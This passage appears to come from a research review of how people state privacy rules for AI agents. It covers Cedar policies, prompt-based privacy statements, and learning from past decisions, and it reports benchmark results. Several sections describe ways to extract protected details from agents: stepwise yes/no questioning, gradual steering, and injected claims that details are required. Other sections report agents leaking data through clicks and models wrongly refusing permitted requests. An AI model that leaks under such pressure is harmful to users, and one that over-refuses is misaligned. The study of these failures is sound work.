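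An interface can prompt users to resolve a conflict while they are writing the rules. In *Oops, I Did it Again*, a study of Facebook users' privacy settings, participants were asked to set up policies that the controls couldn't express. Warnings about possible errors helped little on their own, but participants made significantly fewer errors when the warnings came with choices. A selling app could therefore show the question "Should a buyer you don't know get your address once you've confirmed the pickup?" and write the exception for the user.

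### What Cedar changes

Cedar, an access-control language that Amazon released as open source in 2023, has a much smaller syntax than XACML and removes the choice of combining algorithm. It refuses every request unless a `permit` policy allows it, and a matching `forbid` policy always wins. The order of the policies makes no difference. The two keyboard rules look like this:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"seller-agent",
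  action == Action::"disclose",
  resource == Data::"street-address"
)
when {
  context.purpose == "collect-keyboard" &&
  context.recipient.pickupConfirmedByUser
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"disclose",
  resource == Data::"street-address"
)
unless { context.recipient.isContact };
```

In Cedar, the principal is whoever performs the action. Here that is the agent, so the buyer is described in the context, which holds further facts about the request. Cedar returns Deny when the buyer is a stranger whose pickup the user has confirmed. To share the address with that buyer, the user has to widen the exception to `isContact || pickupConfirmedByUser`, or delete the `forbid` policy and rely on the default.

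Fixed precedence makes the result easy for a developer to predict and suits formal analysis. But it also means a new `permit` can never override an existing `forbid`, which was the difficulty in Jana's task. An app for ordinary users would do well to write mostly `permit` policies and keep `forbid` for absolute bans.

Cedar also handles errors differently. If a policy causes an error, for instance because a fact is missing, Cedar skips that policy and evaluates the rest. This is safe for a `permit` but not for a `forbid`. If `isContact` were missing for a confirmed buyer, Cedar would skip the ban on strangers and allow the address to be disclosed. In XACML, the same error under deny-overrides gives Indeterminate if the fact is marked as required. Cedar's main protection is a validator, which checks policies before use against a declared list of the available facts and their types. The validator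 can reject a policy that relies on an optional fact without first checking that it exists, but the app still has to supply data that matches the list.

Cedar has no equivalent of XACML's obligations, so a Deny decision cannot include an instruction to give the neighbourhood instead. The app must make a second request for the neighbourhood, and that request needs its own `permit` policy. This takes slightly more work, but the user has a separate rule for each level of detail.

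AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, sends tool calls through a gateway that can check each one against Cedar policies before the tool runs. A policy can refer to the user, the tool and the tool's inputs, so a shop could let its agent issue refunds only below a certain amount. AgentCore can also draft Cedar policies from a description in English, although someone still has to check that the draft matches the description.

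A refund is easy to check because its amount is a separate input. A general messaging tool takes the whole message as one input, and Cedar's only text-matching operator matches fixed characters and wildcards, so a ban on "12 Elm Street" would miss "number twelve, Elm St". A better design for the keyboard sale is a tool called `share_address` whose only input is the buyer's account. Cedar can then check whether the user has confirmed that buyer, and the tool can insert the address without showing it to the agent. The agent could still hint at the location through the ordinary messaging tool, because no Cedar policy can list in advance every landmark it might mention.

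## Stating the rules in plain language

A privacy statement is written in ordinary language and relies on a language model's ability to recognise indirect disclosures. For example, a model can recognise that "the blue door opposite the bakery" gives away an address, although an access rule is unlikely to cover that description. The software puts the statement into the model's prompt, along with the request, the recipient's name and any relevant context. The model then decides whether to share the information, and usually gives a reason.

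The agent can make this judgment itself while it writes a reply, or a second model can check the draft before it goes out. Either way, the prompt contains the seller's statement and possibly the buyer's messages, and the wording of any of this text can affect the decision. A seller can write a statement in a few minutes without learning XACML or Cedar, but gives up deterministic enforcement.

### A principle, a rule of thumb and a concrete rule

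*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain et al., 2025) let people write whatever they liked in their privacy statements. A statement could contain a principle ("I am very concerned about my privacy"), a rule of thumb ("I tend to allow access when there is a clear and immediate benefit") or a concrete rule ("I share location only for the purpose of navigation"). The table shows how much each kind would help the agent in the keyboard sale.

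| Request | Principle: "I'm careful about who knows where I live" | Rule of thumb: "Give a buyer only what they need for the next step" | Concrete rule: "Street address only after I have confirmed the pickup; before that, the neighbourhood" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer asks where the keyboard is | unclear | probably the neighbourhood | the neighbourhood |
| The buyer offers to come right now | unclear | probably the street address | the neighbourhood, until the user confirms |
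| A confirmed buyer asks for the street address | unclear | the street address | the street address |
| A confirmed buyer asks for a phone number | unclear | no, since Marketplace messages are enough | not covered |
| A courier asks for the street address | unclear | not covered | not covered |

The principle may make the model more cautious, but it doesn't settle any of the five requests. The rule of thumb is the only one that helps with the phone number. It fails when the buyer offers to come right now, because that offer alone can create a need for the address. The concrete rule handles that case correctly.

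A good statement can therefore start with the concrete rule and use the rule of thumb for everything else:

> A buyer may have my street address only after I have confirmed that buyer's pickup in the app. It doesn't count if the buyer tells you it's confirmed. Before that, give the neighbourhood at most, however often they ask, and don't mention landmarks. For anything else, share only what the buyer needs to collect the keyboard. If you can't tell, ask me.

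The app should also put its record of the confirmation into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on the chat for it.

### What a statement adds to the model's own judgment

Groschupp and colleagues tested privacy statements on smartphone permissions. They asked 307 people in the United States and Britain four questions about what they were comfortable sharing, how they weighed privacy against convenience, which information they found sensitive and whom they trusted. Each person's answers, which took a median of about eight minutes to write, became their privacy statement.

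Participants then decided whether popular apps such as Uber and WhatsApp could use their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. Most questions named only the app and the permission, while others described a situation, such as pressing the button to start a video call. Participants made 14,682 decisions, excluding answers such as "not sure". GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 decided on the same requests, first without each participant's statement and then with it.

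| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with statement | Mistral alone | Mistral with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 66.5% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Wrong disclosure | 16.4% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Wrong refusal | 17.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% | 23.7% |

The statements raised agreement by only 3 to 4 percentage points. They mainly made the models more cautious, which cut wrong disclosures by more than a third and slightly increased wrong refusals. For comparison, a program that refused everything would have agreed with the users 56% of the time.

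Individual results varied widely around these averages. With the statement, GPT-4o agreed with one user on 22% of decisions and with another on all of them. The statement raised agreement by up to 55 points for some users and lowered it by up to 33 for others. The researchers read the statements of the ten users whose agreement rose most and the ten whose agreement fell most. Those in the first group had strong views and acted on them, like the person who wrote that they grant every permission an app requests. Some in the second group had written equally strong statements but then decided the opposite way. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little guidance.

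Longer statements worked slightly better, but length accounts for only about 3% of the variation between users (a correlation of 0.18). People who wrote their statement in a form did about as well as those who talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. Asking about phones specifically, rather than about sharing in general, made no clear difference. The study didn't compare principles with concrete rules, so it can't show how much a user gains by being specific.

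The models' own tendencies also persisted when users provided statements. More than two-thirds of users refused each of 31 app permissions. Without a statement, GPT-4o refused 28 of these and allowed 3. With users' statements, it refused the 28 in 91% of cases but the other 3 in only 35%. A user whose preference differs from the model's default may therefore need to state it more forcefully than a user who shares the default.

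### Confidence, feedback and examples

A system can also let the model decide only the requests it is confident about and pass the rest to the user. Groschupp and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its answer. When GPT-4o had to be 100% confident to approve a request but only 50% confident to refuse one, it decided 64.3% of the requests and made no wrong disclosures.

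That result is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o had originally refused about 65% of all requests (the 56% that users refused, minus the 10% it wrongly approved, plus the 19% it wrongly refused). Nearly all its decisions under the strict setting must therefore have been refusals, leaving nearly every approval to the user. About 30% of its decisions were wrong refusals. In the keyboard sale, such an agent would never give out the address without asking, even after the user had confirmed the pickup.

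The method also depends on the model. GPT-4o tended to be more confident when more users agreed with its answer, but GPT-4.1 did not, and GPT-5 didn't provide the probabilities.

The researchers then added eight of each user's own decisions to the prompt so the model could learn from them. Agreement fell by about one point. Wrong disclosures fell by 5 to 7 points, but wrong refusals rose by 7 to 8. For 71 users who had given specific feedback on the model's decisions, adding that feedback raised agreement by 1.0 point, and adding both the feedback and the eight decisions raised it by 1.4. These additions, too, mostly made the model more cautious.

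GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 are old models, and newer ones may follow a statement more closely, but they would still have to work with statements that contradict what the user does. Agents also face a harder situation than the one in the study. The models already had information about the apps, and the researchers assumed that no app would try to manipulate the decision. A seller's agent has no information about the buyer except what the buyer writes.

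### Were users corrected or persuaded?

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of GPT-4o's decisions, along with its reasons. In 611 cases, the participant had approved a request that the model refused, or refused one that it approved. Participants accepted the model's decision in 49% of these cases, rejected it in 42% and were unsure in the rest.

The paper's most optimistic estimate, that the model succeeds in 79% to 99% of cases, depends partly on interpreting these changes of mind as correct decisions by the model. For requests without a described situation, for example, the model agreed with users 71% of the time, and users who disagreed later took its side in 55% of those cases, which gives 71 + 0.55 × 29 = 87%.

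Some evidence suggests that the model corrected real mistakes. The researchers had picked twelve situations with a fairly clear answer, such as allowing the camera for a video call. When users and the model disagreed on these, the model had the expected answer 86% of the time. Users who changed their minds often said that the model had considered what the app does, which they may have overlooked. Users were also selective, siding with the model in 60% of cases where they had approved and it refused, but in only 27% where they had refused and it approved. If any fluent explanation could persuade them, the two figures should be closer.

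But participants only saw an argument for the model's side, and a single question covered both the decision and the reasoning. People may also accept a cautious argument more easily in a study about permissions, whether or not it fits their wishes. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate correctness from persuasiveness. To separate them, they could show some users an equally fluent explanation for the opposite decision, then ask everyone again a week later without any explanation. Users who had noticed a real mistake should still give their new answer the second time.

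Until someone runs such a test, an agent that disagrees with a user's rule should only suggest a change. If GPT-4o predicts that giving the address early would speed up the keyboard sale, it can tell the user, but it should follow the rule until the user changes it.

### Hiding details from an outside model

The company that runs a language model can also receive a disclosure. Suppose the keyboard seller wants a powerful commercial model to improve a message to a buyer but doesn't want the model's provider to learn the address. For cases like this, *Controlling What You Share* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2025) puts a smaller model on the user's own computer.

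The small model reads the query and a privacy profile, a statement of what the outside model may learn. If it can rewrite the query without revealing anything protected, it sends the rewritten query to the outside model and uses the reply to answer the original query. Otherwise, it answers the query itself.

To test this, the researchers built PEEP, a dataset of 15,282 real chatbot queries that contain personal information. A language model listed the personal details in each query, from phone numbers to religion and hobbies. The researchers then randomly chose which details an imaginary user wanted to protect, usually with even odds, and another model wrote a profile stating those preferences. The profiles vary in tone, and an aggressive one begins "Don't even think about sharing the names".

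An AI judge checked whether the outside model could find or deduce each detail from the rewritten query. A second judge compared the final answer with GPT-4o's answer to the original query. The table includes Presidio, a Microsoft tool that removes standard identifiers such as names and phone numbers without reading the profile.

| Software that rewrites the query | Protected details leaked | Permitted details passed on | Final answer at least as good as GPT-4o's |
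|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 39% | 44% | 51% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 8% | 25% | 53% |
| The same model after training on the task | 6% | 33% | 68% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 12% | 56% | 67% |

All the models passed on permitted details more often than protected ones, so the profiles had an effect. But the small models also withheld most of the permitted details. The trained model leaked no email addresses or credit card numbers, but it leaked 12% of the protected details about religion and 10% of those about habits. In a further test, with profiles based on the real preferences of 43 people, the trained model's overall leakage rose from 6% to 13%.

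The researchers read 100 cases in which the untrained small model ended up with a worse answer than GPT-4o. In 33 of them it removed harmless details, in 13 it dropped part of the task, and in 13 it leaked something protected. One rewrite replaced "a bottle of Jagermeister" with "a bottle of a strong drink", although alcohol consumption was protected in the user's profile. Even in the paper's introductory example, the user asks the model not to share that they like the outdoors, but the rewritten query includes "spending time outdoors".

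In 7 of the 100 cases, the model copied something from the privacy profile into the query. A profile that names a secret to protect it gives the model another chance to repeat it. The keyboard seller should therefore write "don't mention who else lives here" rather than "don't tell anyone that Sam is home alone from six".

These results come from Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, all old models. A newer small model would probably leak less, but it would still have to guess what the outside model can deduce.

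### What agents give away without a specific rule

*SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) measured what web agents reveal when they have a task but no specific disclosure rule. Its 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay included personal details that the purchase didn't require. In one, an imaginary user who recently divorced needs cheap glucose test strips. An agent can reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a category such as divorce party supplies.

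The researchers ran every task with two agent programs and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini), for a total of 1,080 runs. Agents revealed unnecessary details in every combination. The paper's main finding is that agents revealed five times as much through clicks and other navigation as through typed text. This ratio comes from GPT-4o on Amazon with the program Browser-Use, where the researchers counted 905 explicit disclosures through navigation and 182 through text. The ratio falls below two if one also counts details that a website could only infer. On eBay, the same model and program revealed more through text. Some of the details, such as a preference for Bluetooth, were not sensitive.

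Even so, a rule that covers only messages misses important disclosures an agent makes through web forms. If the keyboard seller's agent ticks "second floor, no lift" while comparing couriers, it gives the courier's website information about the seller's home before anyone has sent a message.

The researchers also tried a general warning, telling the agent to "be careful and not utilize any irrelevant information within the given prompt". Unnecessary disclosures rose from 59 to 86 per 100 actions. The researchers suspect the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. They tested the warning on only 13 imaginary users and one model, GPT-4o, so the result may not hold for other models, but it is a reason to test a vague warning before relying on it.

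Removing the unnecessary details before the agent started worked better. In most settings it also raised the agent's task completion rate, by up to 18 percentage points. For the keyboard sale, keeping the flatmate's schedule out of the agent's prompt would be safer than asking the agent not to mention it.

Commercial products can have the same problem. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* describes a September 2025 test in which Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, copied a user's conversation history into other companies' search pages. Newer research also shows that agents need more than their default behaviour. *PrivacyFlow* (October 2026) found that six models without added safeguards consistently failed to protect users' privacy, although they did well on the tasks.

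### How well newer models obey a stated rule

Newer models follow an explicit rule much more reliably. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a document about a user, a task and a written privacy policy, and had another model question them. The five types of policy listed forbidden fields, named a whole category, allowed disclosure only under a condition, allowed only a less detailed answer, or conflicted with the task. The keyboard rule combines a condition with a less detailed answer.

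The best models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, withheld more than 99% of the protected details and still shared most of what the task needed. The weakest small models leaked more than half of them. Some models protected details well but also withheld information the task needed. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, withheld 98% of the protected details but shared only about 75% of the necessary ones. The type of policy made little difference, though conditional policies did slightly better than the others.

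The way the other side asked mattered more. Models leaked most when asked a series of yes-or-no questions, but gradually steering the conversation toward the protected detail was also effective. A keyboard buyer could ask whether the flat is north of the station, then whether it's on the main road, and soon work out where it is.

The 99% is probably too high. Zheng and colleagues used an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, to ask the questions. Their scoring program searched the conversation for the protected values and could miss a paraphrase, especially where the policy allowed a less detailed answer.

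A refusal can also reveal the secret. *Keep Security!*, a 2025 benchmark, gave models confidential topics and asked about them directly and indirectly. One model replied that it couldn't provide details of certain concerns about a remote control, which revealed that someone had concerns. Similarly, an agent that writes "I'm not allowed to say when my flatmate is home alone" reveals that the flatmate is sometimes home alone.

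Pressure and long conversations weaken written rules further. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added text claiming that protected details were required, and DeepSeek and Claude models broke a stated rule in 40 of 90 trials. *Got a Secret?* (2026) simulated an online community of agents over 25 rounds. An explicit privacy instruction reduced leaks but didn't stop them, and agents were more likely to reveal something after others in the conversation had done so. A buyer who chats about their own family might similarly lead a seller's agent to reveal something.

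Stricter instructions can also make agents less useful. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Kimi-K3, on workplace tasks that an agent could always complete without disclosing anything inappropriate. Stronger privacy instructions reduced inappropriate disclosures, but the agents also shared less of the information the tasks required. Agents were more likely to pass on inappropriate details that looked relevant to the task. In the keyboard sale, an agent would be more likely to reveal that the seller is at the doctor's until six than to reveal the seller's religion, because the buyer needs to know when to come.

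*PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for GPT-5.5 on a test based on general norms rather than a user's own rules. The model disclosed 2.6% of the items it should have withheld, but included only 46.3% of the items the task needed. Both figures are uncertain because a language model decided which items were appropriate, which the paper notes probably favoured GPT-5.5. On the paper's own test, GPT-5.5 left out less than the open-weight models.

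### Setting the disclosure level inside the model

Most users will have more than one rule, and the closest test of many rules at once used small, older models. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) gave each model a profile with 26 personal details and a policy that marked each one as allowed or denied. The strictest of the four policies allowed only the user's name. The others allowed contact details, health information or preferences such as favourite food. Each question asked for one detail, and the model had to refuse if the policy denied it or the task didn't need it.

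The instructions specified exactly what to do with a denied detail, but the models still made many errors. Qwen2.5 7B mostly refused too much, and Gemma 3 4B mostly disclosed too much. The paper reports that Qwen ignored the policy in 51% of the relevant cases and Gemma in 74%. The figure for Qwen is misleading because it counts every case in which the policy made refusal the right answer but the model's behaviour stayed the same, including cases where Qwen would have refused anyway.

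Kim and colleagues then tried to control the models through their attention heads, the small components that determine which parts of the text influence the model at a given point. A model has hundreds of these heads. The researchers used 100 examples each of three situations: the model should answer, the user's policy requires a refusal, or the task doesn't need the detail. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the situation from the head's output. They kept the heads whose classifiers did best and calculated those heads' average output in each situation.

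When a new question arrives, the selected heads' classifiers vote on which situation it is. If they vote for a refusal, the software replaces the heads' outputs with the average for that kind of refusal. If they vote for an answer, it adjusts each output instead:

new output = old output + α × d

Here d is the direction from the average refusal to the average answer, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. In this case the software doesn't replace the output, because that could erase the detail the model is supposed to give.

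The table shows simple averages over the four policies.

| Model | Wrong refusals, policy in prompt only | Wrong refusals, with intervention | Wrong disclosures, policy in prompt only | Wrong disclosures, with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 21% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63% | 26% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 9% | 38% | 9% |

Unlike the privacy statements in the smartphone study, the intervention mostly reduced one error without increasing the other. Changing randomly chosen heads in Qwen2.5 7B helped much less, which suggests the selected heads matter for disclosure. The method also reduced both errors when the researchers picked the allowed details at random, though they tested this only on Qwen2.5 3B.

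The method still makes too many errors to be trusted with a street address. It also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have, and it may be less necessary for newer models. Every policy in the test was a fixed list of allowed and denied details, but the keyboard rule allows the street address only once the user confirms a pickup. The software would need to register the confirmation and update the policy before the heads' classifiers vote.

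## Teaching the agent from examples of past decisions

The forms described so far all require the user to state a preference. An agent can also learn from the user's past answers. Each example records one request (what data, about whom, who wants it, for what purpose and under what condition) and the user's answer. It usually leaves out the user's reason, so one answer fits many different rules.

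Suppose three buyers have asked the keyboard seller for the street address:

| Buyer | Price agreed | Wants to come | User has confirmed the pickup | User's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | no | evening | no | refuse |
| Ben | yes | midday | yes | share |
| Chloe | yes | evening | no | refuse |

After the first two answers, the agent might conclude that buyers get the address once they agree on a price. Chloe's request rules that out. The seller's actual rule, "only after I have confirmed the pickup", fits all three answers, but so does "only for daytime visits". The two rules give different answers when a fourth buyer, Dev, wants to come at midday and the seller hasn't confirmed the pickup.

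Three yes-or-no facts can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. A rule assigns an answer to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Each answer about a new combination halves that number, which leaves 32 rules after three answers. Many of the 32 are silly, but they can't be identified from the examples alone. A learning system has to use other information to choose among them, such as what similar people decided, what most people consider normal, or what follows logically from an earlier answer.

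### Location sharing and phone permissions

Researchers tried having software learn from examples well before language models. In the late 2000s, Norman Sadeh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built PeopleFinder, an application that let people share their location with friends and colleagues under rules they wrote themselves. Participants also reviewed individual requests and said whether they were happy with the result. Software that learned from this feedback predicted their wishes better than their own rules did.

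The comparison somewhat favoured the software, because it learned from the same kind of judgment that the researchers used to score it, while the participants had to write rules for situations they hadn't met yet. But anyone who writes rules for an agent has the same problem.

Setting a phone's app permissions takes well over a hundred decisions, according to Spice's *It's Automatic* (2016). Liu, Andersen and colleagues, in *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), tested a privacy assistant on people's own Android phones. The assistant asked a few questions about the user's apps, matched the answers to one of several profiles that the researchers had derived from 84 earlier participants' settings, and recommended settings based on that profile.

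Of the 72 participants, 49 used the assistant, and they adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. The assistant then sent them daily reminders about privacy. They engaged with these but changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted.

The 78.7% measures acceptance, and people can accept a bad recommendation. The 5.1% is better evidence that the settings suited users, though some may not have bothered to change settings they disliked, just as the Columbia students left most of their Facebook violations alone. Phone apps in 2016 also asked for a short, fixed list of permissions. An agent gets requests that no earlier user has answered, so a ready-made profile may not cover them.

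### Combining a user's answers with other people's

The model that Wu and colleagues built for agents can handle new kinds of data. They trained and tested it on answers from their study of an imagined assistant.

One part of the model uses collaborative filtering, the method by which a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each request, in which most cells are empty because nobody has answered everything. The software gives every user and every request a list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the known answers. To fill an empty cell, it multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results:

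score = u₁r₁ + u₂r₂ + u₃r₃ + …

Here u is the user's list and r is the request's. The software predicts "share" if the score is above a threshold. If nobody has been asked for a door code before, there is no column for it, and collaborative filtering can't make a prediction.

The other part uses in-context learning, in which a language model infers a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. OpenAI's o3-mini received the user's earlier answers, age group, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The prompt also included the collaborative filter's most confident predictions, which covered 35% of requests. The language model then predicted whether the user would share the data and gave its confidence in that prediction. Adding the filter's less confident predictions to the prompt made the combined model worse.

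The researchers tested the model on 7,563 answers from 181 participants, hiding the answers it had to predict. The table shows how much the user's own history helped. A query is a task given to the assistant and can involve several kinds of data.

| Earlier queries from this user | Correct predictions | Wrong disclosures, as a share of what the user refused | Wrong refusals, as a share of what the user allowed |
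|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Participants had allowed 69% of these requests, so a program that always shared would have been more accurate than the model, at 66.9%, while disclosing everything they refused. The user's first few answers improve accuracy the most. Other people's answers add little once the user has a history. Without the collaborative filter, o3-mini still reached 84.4% accuracy, although adding the filter reduced wrong disclosures from 17.9% to 15.2%.

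Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy when the model decides only the requests it is confident about, which make up 25.9% of the total. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would decide about 259, get 14 or 15 of them wrong, and leave 741 for the user. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better under a strict threshold, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, but it can't handle data it hasn't seen before.

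The combined model's accuracy varied by type of data and by person. It was always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details. When users would have shared their payment details, the model wrongly withheld them 87.5% of the time. It also did badly with people whose answers varied by context. One participant readily shared data about travel, health and the smart home but tended to refuse for shopping, finance and social life. The model got 49.0% of this person's answers right, about the same as random guessing.

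The test was probably easier than the real task. It used only "always share" and "never share" answers. In more than half of all answers, participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and they were presumably less certain about those requests. A newer language model would probably generalise better than o3-mini, but it couldn't determine why the seller refused Ana and Chloe unless the seller told it.

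### Deciding only what follows from an earlier answer

Flemings and colleagues take a stricter approach with ARIEL, a system that decides a request only if an earlier answer entails the answer to the new one. For example, approval to give a bank a full Social Security number also covers giving it part of the number. ARIEL describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity and then works in four steps.

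1. **Ordering.** Before any request arrives, a language model arranges the possible values of each parameter into levels. Data types run from least to most sensitive, senders from most to least authority, recipients from most to least trusted, and transmission principles from the strongest safeguards and most relevant purpose to the weakest. There is no ordering for the data subject, which is the same in every request. The model works from the user's earlier answers and fills the gaps with general norms. If a user shared something with their parents but refused friends the same thing, parents get a more trusted level.
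2. **Comparison.** When a request arrives, ARIEL looks for earlier requests that differ from it in at most one parameter. The language model finds the levels of the two values that differ.
3. **Entailment.** An ordinary program applies two rules. An earlier approval covers the new request if the new value is at the same level or a lower one. An earlier refusal covers it if the new value is at the same level or a higher one.
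4. **Decision.** Each earlier answer that covers the request counts as one vote, and the majority decides. If there are no votes, or the votes are tied, ARIEL escalates the request to the user.

Suppose the partial Social Security number is at level 3 and the full number at level 4. With the same recipient and purpose, the two rules give these results:

| Earlier answer | New request | Comparison | Result |
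|---|---|---|---|
| shared the full number | partial number | 3 is below 4 | share |
| refused the partial number | full number | 4 is above 3 | refuse |
| shared the partial number | full number | 4 is above 3, so the approval doesn't cover it | ask the user |
| refused the full number | partial number | 3 is below 4, so the refusal doesn't cover it | ask the user |

The bottom two rows show why ARIEL has to ask. Someone who gave a bank the last four digits may or may not be willing to give it the rest.

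If the keyboard seller had given the address only to buyers who had confirmed pickup, ARIEL would correctly ask before giving it to an unconfirmed buyer, as long as the language model ranked "pickup confirmed" as a stronger safeguard than "pickup unconfirmed".

The orderings can still group together details that a user wants to treat differently. Flemings and colleagues show an ordering that Gemini 2.5 Pro made for a user in their data. It puts contact information at level 4, "sensitive personal and location information" at level 5 and health data at level 6. A neighbourhood and a street address are both location information. If they share a level, the seller's permission to give an unconfirmed buyer the neighbourhood also covers the street address, which the seller wanted to withhold.

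An approval also spreads to lower levels regardless of what the task needs. With this ordering, a seller who gives a confirmed buyer the address has also approved giving out a phone number, because contact information is at a lower level. Inferring approval this way is sound when the lower-level item is contained in the approved one, as part of a Social Security number is in the full number. But an address doesn't contain a phone number, so the seller's approval to share the phone number is only a guess.

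### How much the logic adds

Flemings and colleagues measure ARIEL with the F1 score, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's approvals that the user would also have approved. Recall is the share of the requests the user would approve that the agent also approved. If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose an agent approves 100 requests, and the user would have approved 80 of these and 120 in total. Precision is then 80%, recall is 67% and F1 is 73%. The researchers calculate a separate F1 for refusals in the same way.

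The paper tests ARIEL on the smart-home and education surveys, giving it 60 of each person's earlier answers. On the education survey, GPT-5 scored 74.4% for approvals when it had the earlier answers in its prompt and could answer "undetermined". With ARIEL, it scored 84.8%. The gap to a perfect score fell from 25.6 to 15.2 points, a 40.6% reduction in error, which is the paper's main result.

However, ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while GPT-5 alone decided 2,961. The paper also reports how the models did without ARIEL on the requests ARIEL decided and on those it left to the user. For that comparison, they saw the same earlier answers but had to decide every request:

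| Survey and model | Requests ARIEL decided | F1 for approvals: ARIEL | Model alone, same requests | Model alone, remaining requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 69.6% |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 76% | 87.4% | 85.7% | 60.4% |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 68.1% |
| Education, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Education, GPT-5 | 53% | 84.8% | 82.0% | 65.3% |
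| Education, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 84.0% | 81.8% | 68.3% |

On the same requests, the logic adds at most 1.7 points for the smart home and between 2.2 and 5.4 points for education. Most of ARIEL's advantage comes from recognising which requests to leave to the user. This is valuable because the models alone did it poorly. GPT-5, for example, left only 59 of the 3,020 education requests to the user. But to get 40.6% fewer errors, a user would have to answer nearly half of the requests personally.

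ARIEL helped the small model Gemma 3 4B more, raising its score for approvals by 13 points on one survey and 17 on the other. This matters for agents that run on a user's own phone. The paper doesn't report how Gemma alone performed on just the requests that ARIEL decided.

The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's mistakes. Ten came from a wrong ordering, typically because a value such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the user's answers. In five, the model put a value at the wrong level. The other five involved users who contradicted themselves, such as one who refused to share bank details for making transactions but allowed the same disclosure with no stated purpose.

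Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that a single ordering per user is also too simple. Someone might mind a parent knowing their income more than their Social Security number, but feel the opposite about a friend.

The survey data suited ARIEL because every request combined values from fixed lists, so many requests differed in only one parameter. A buyer's message such as "can I swing by after work?" doesn't have that structure. With 20 earlier answers instead of 60, ARIEL's score for approvals fell by only 3.4 points, but it found matching requests much less often and so decided far fewer. The tests didn't cover users with no history or users whose preferences change over time.

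### Learning from other people's judgments

A new user has no past decisions for the agent to learn from, so a developer can instead train it on what other people consider appropriate, as *PrivacyAlign* does. Its dataset contains 3,516 annotations by 599 people recruited online, covering 1,350 pairs of messages that an agent might send. For each pair, annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, chose the better message and explained why.

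In one scenario, an aid worker asks the agent to email a logistics officer the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households that need extra food. One draft contains only those details, while the other adds the children's arm measurements and a mother's medical symptoms. All three annotators preferred the first, and one explained that it "only shares operational data". Unlike a bare yes or no, that explanation also applies to other medical details.

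During training, the agent writes four responses to each scenario. A fixed copy of the original model, given the human annotations for that scenario, compares the responses in pairs and scores each pair from −2 to +2. Training makes the responses that win these comparisons more likely. Very short responses lose points, because an agent could otherwise avoid every leak by saying almost nothing.

In a second method, the researchers trained a separate model to predict annotators' preferences and leak labels, then used its scores as the reward. The table shows the results on 200 new scenarios for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model with downloadable weights, and GPT-5.5. A clean response neither leaks nor omits anything important.

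| Model | Leaked | Omitted | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, judge sees the annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron, separate reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Training with the annotations halved the leaks without increasing omissions. The separate reward model reduced leaks about as much, but it mainly taught the agent to withhold more. This may be partly because the reward model had no access to the annotators' explanations. But its training also left out the omission labels, so the explanations may matter less than this comparison suggests.

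The leak rates would be lower on ordinary errands, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which models had leaked something. AI judges scored the results, though with human annotations to guide them.

The annotators were fluent in English, lived in more than 20 countries and judged invented stories about other people. They often disagreed. Two annotators gave the same answer about a leak 78.4% of the time, or 0.56 after correcting for chance, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *PrivacyAlign* acknowledges that some of this disagreement may be legitimate, and that a single reward doesn't preserve these differences and can't match any one user exactly.

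This training therefore mainly helps users whose preferences are close to the annotators' average. Once a user has made some decisions, those past decisions are a better guide. On the smart-home survey, GPT-5's F1 for approvals was 58.4% when it followed norms drawn from all respondents and 79.0% when it saw the user's own answers.

The seller's past decisions show what the seller is willing to disclose about Sam, the flatmate, but not what Sam would accept. Outside annotators can take Sam's interests into account when they judge a message, which gives their judgments one advantage over the user's history.

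### When the earlier answers were mistakes

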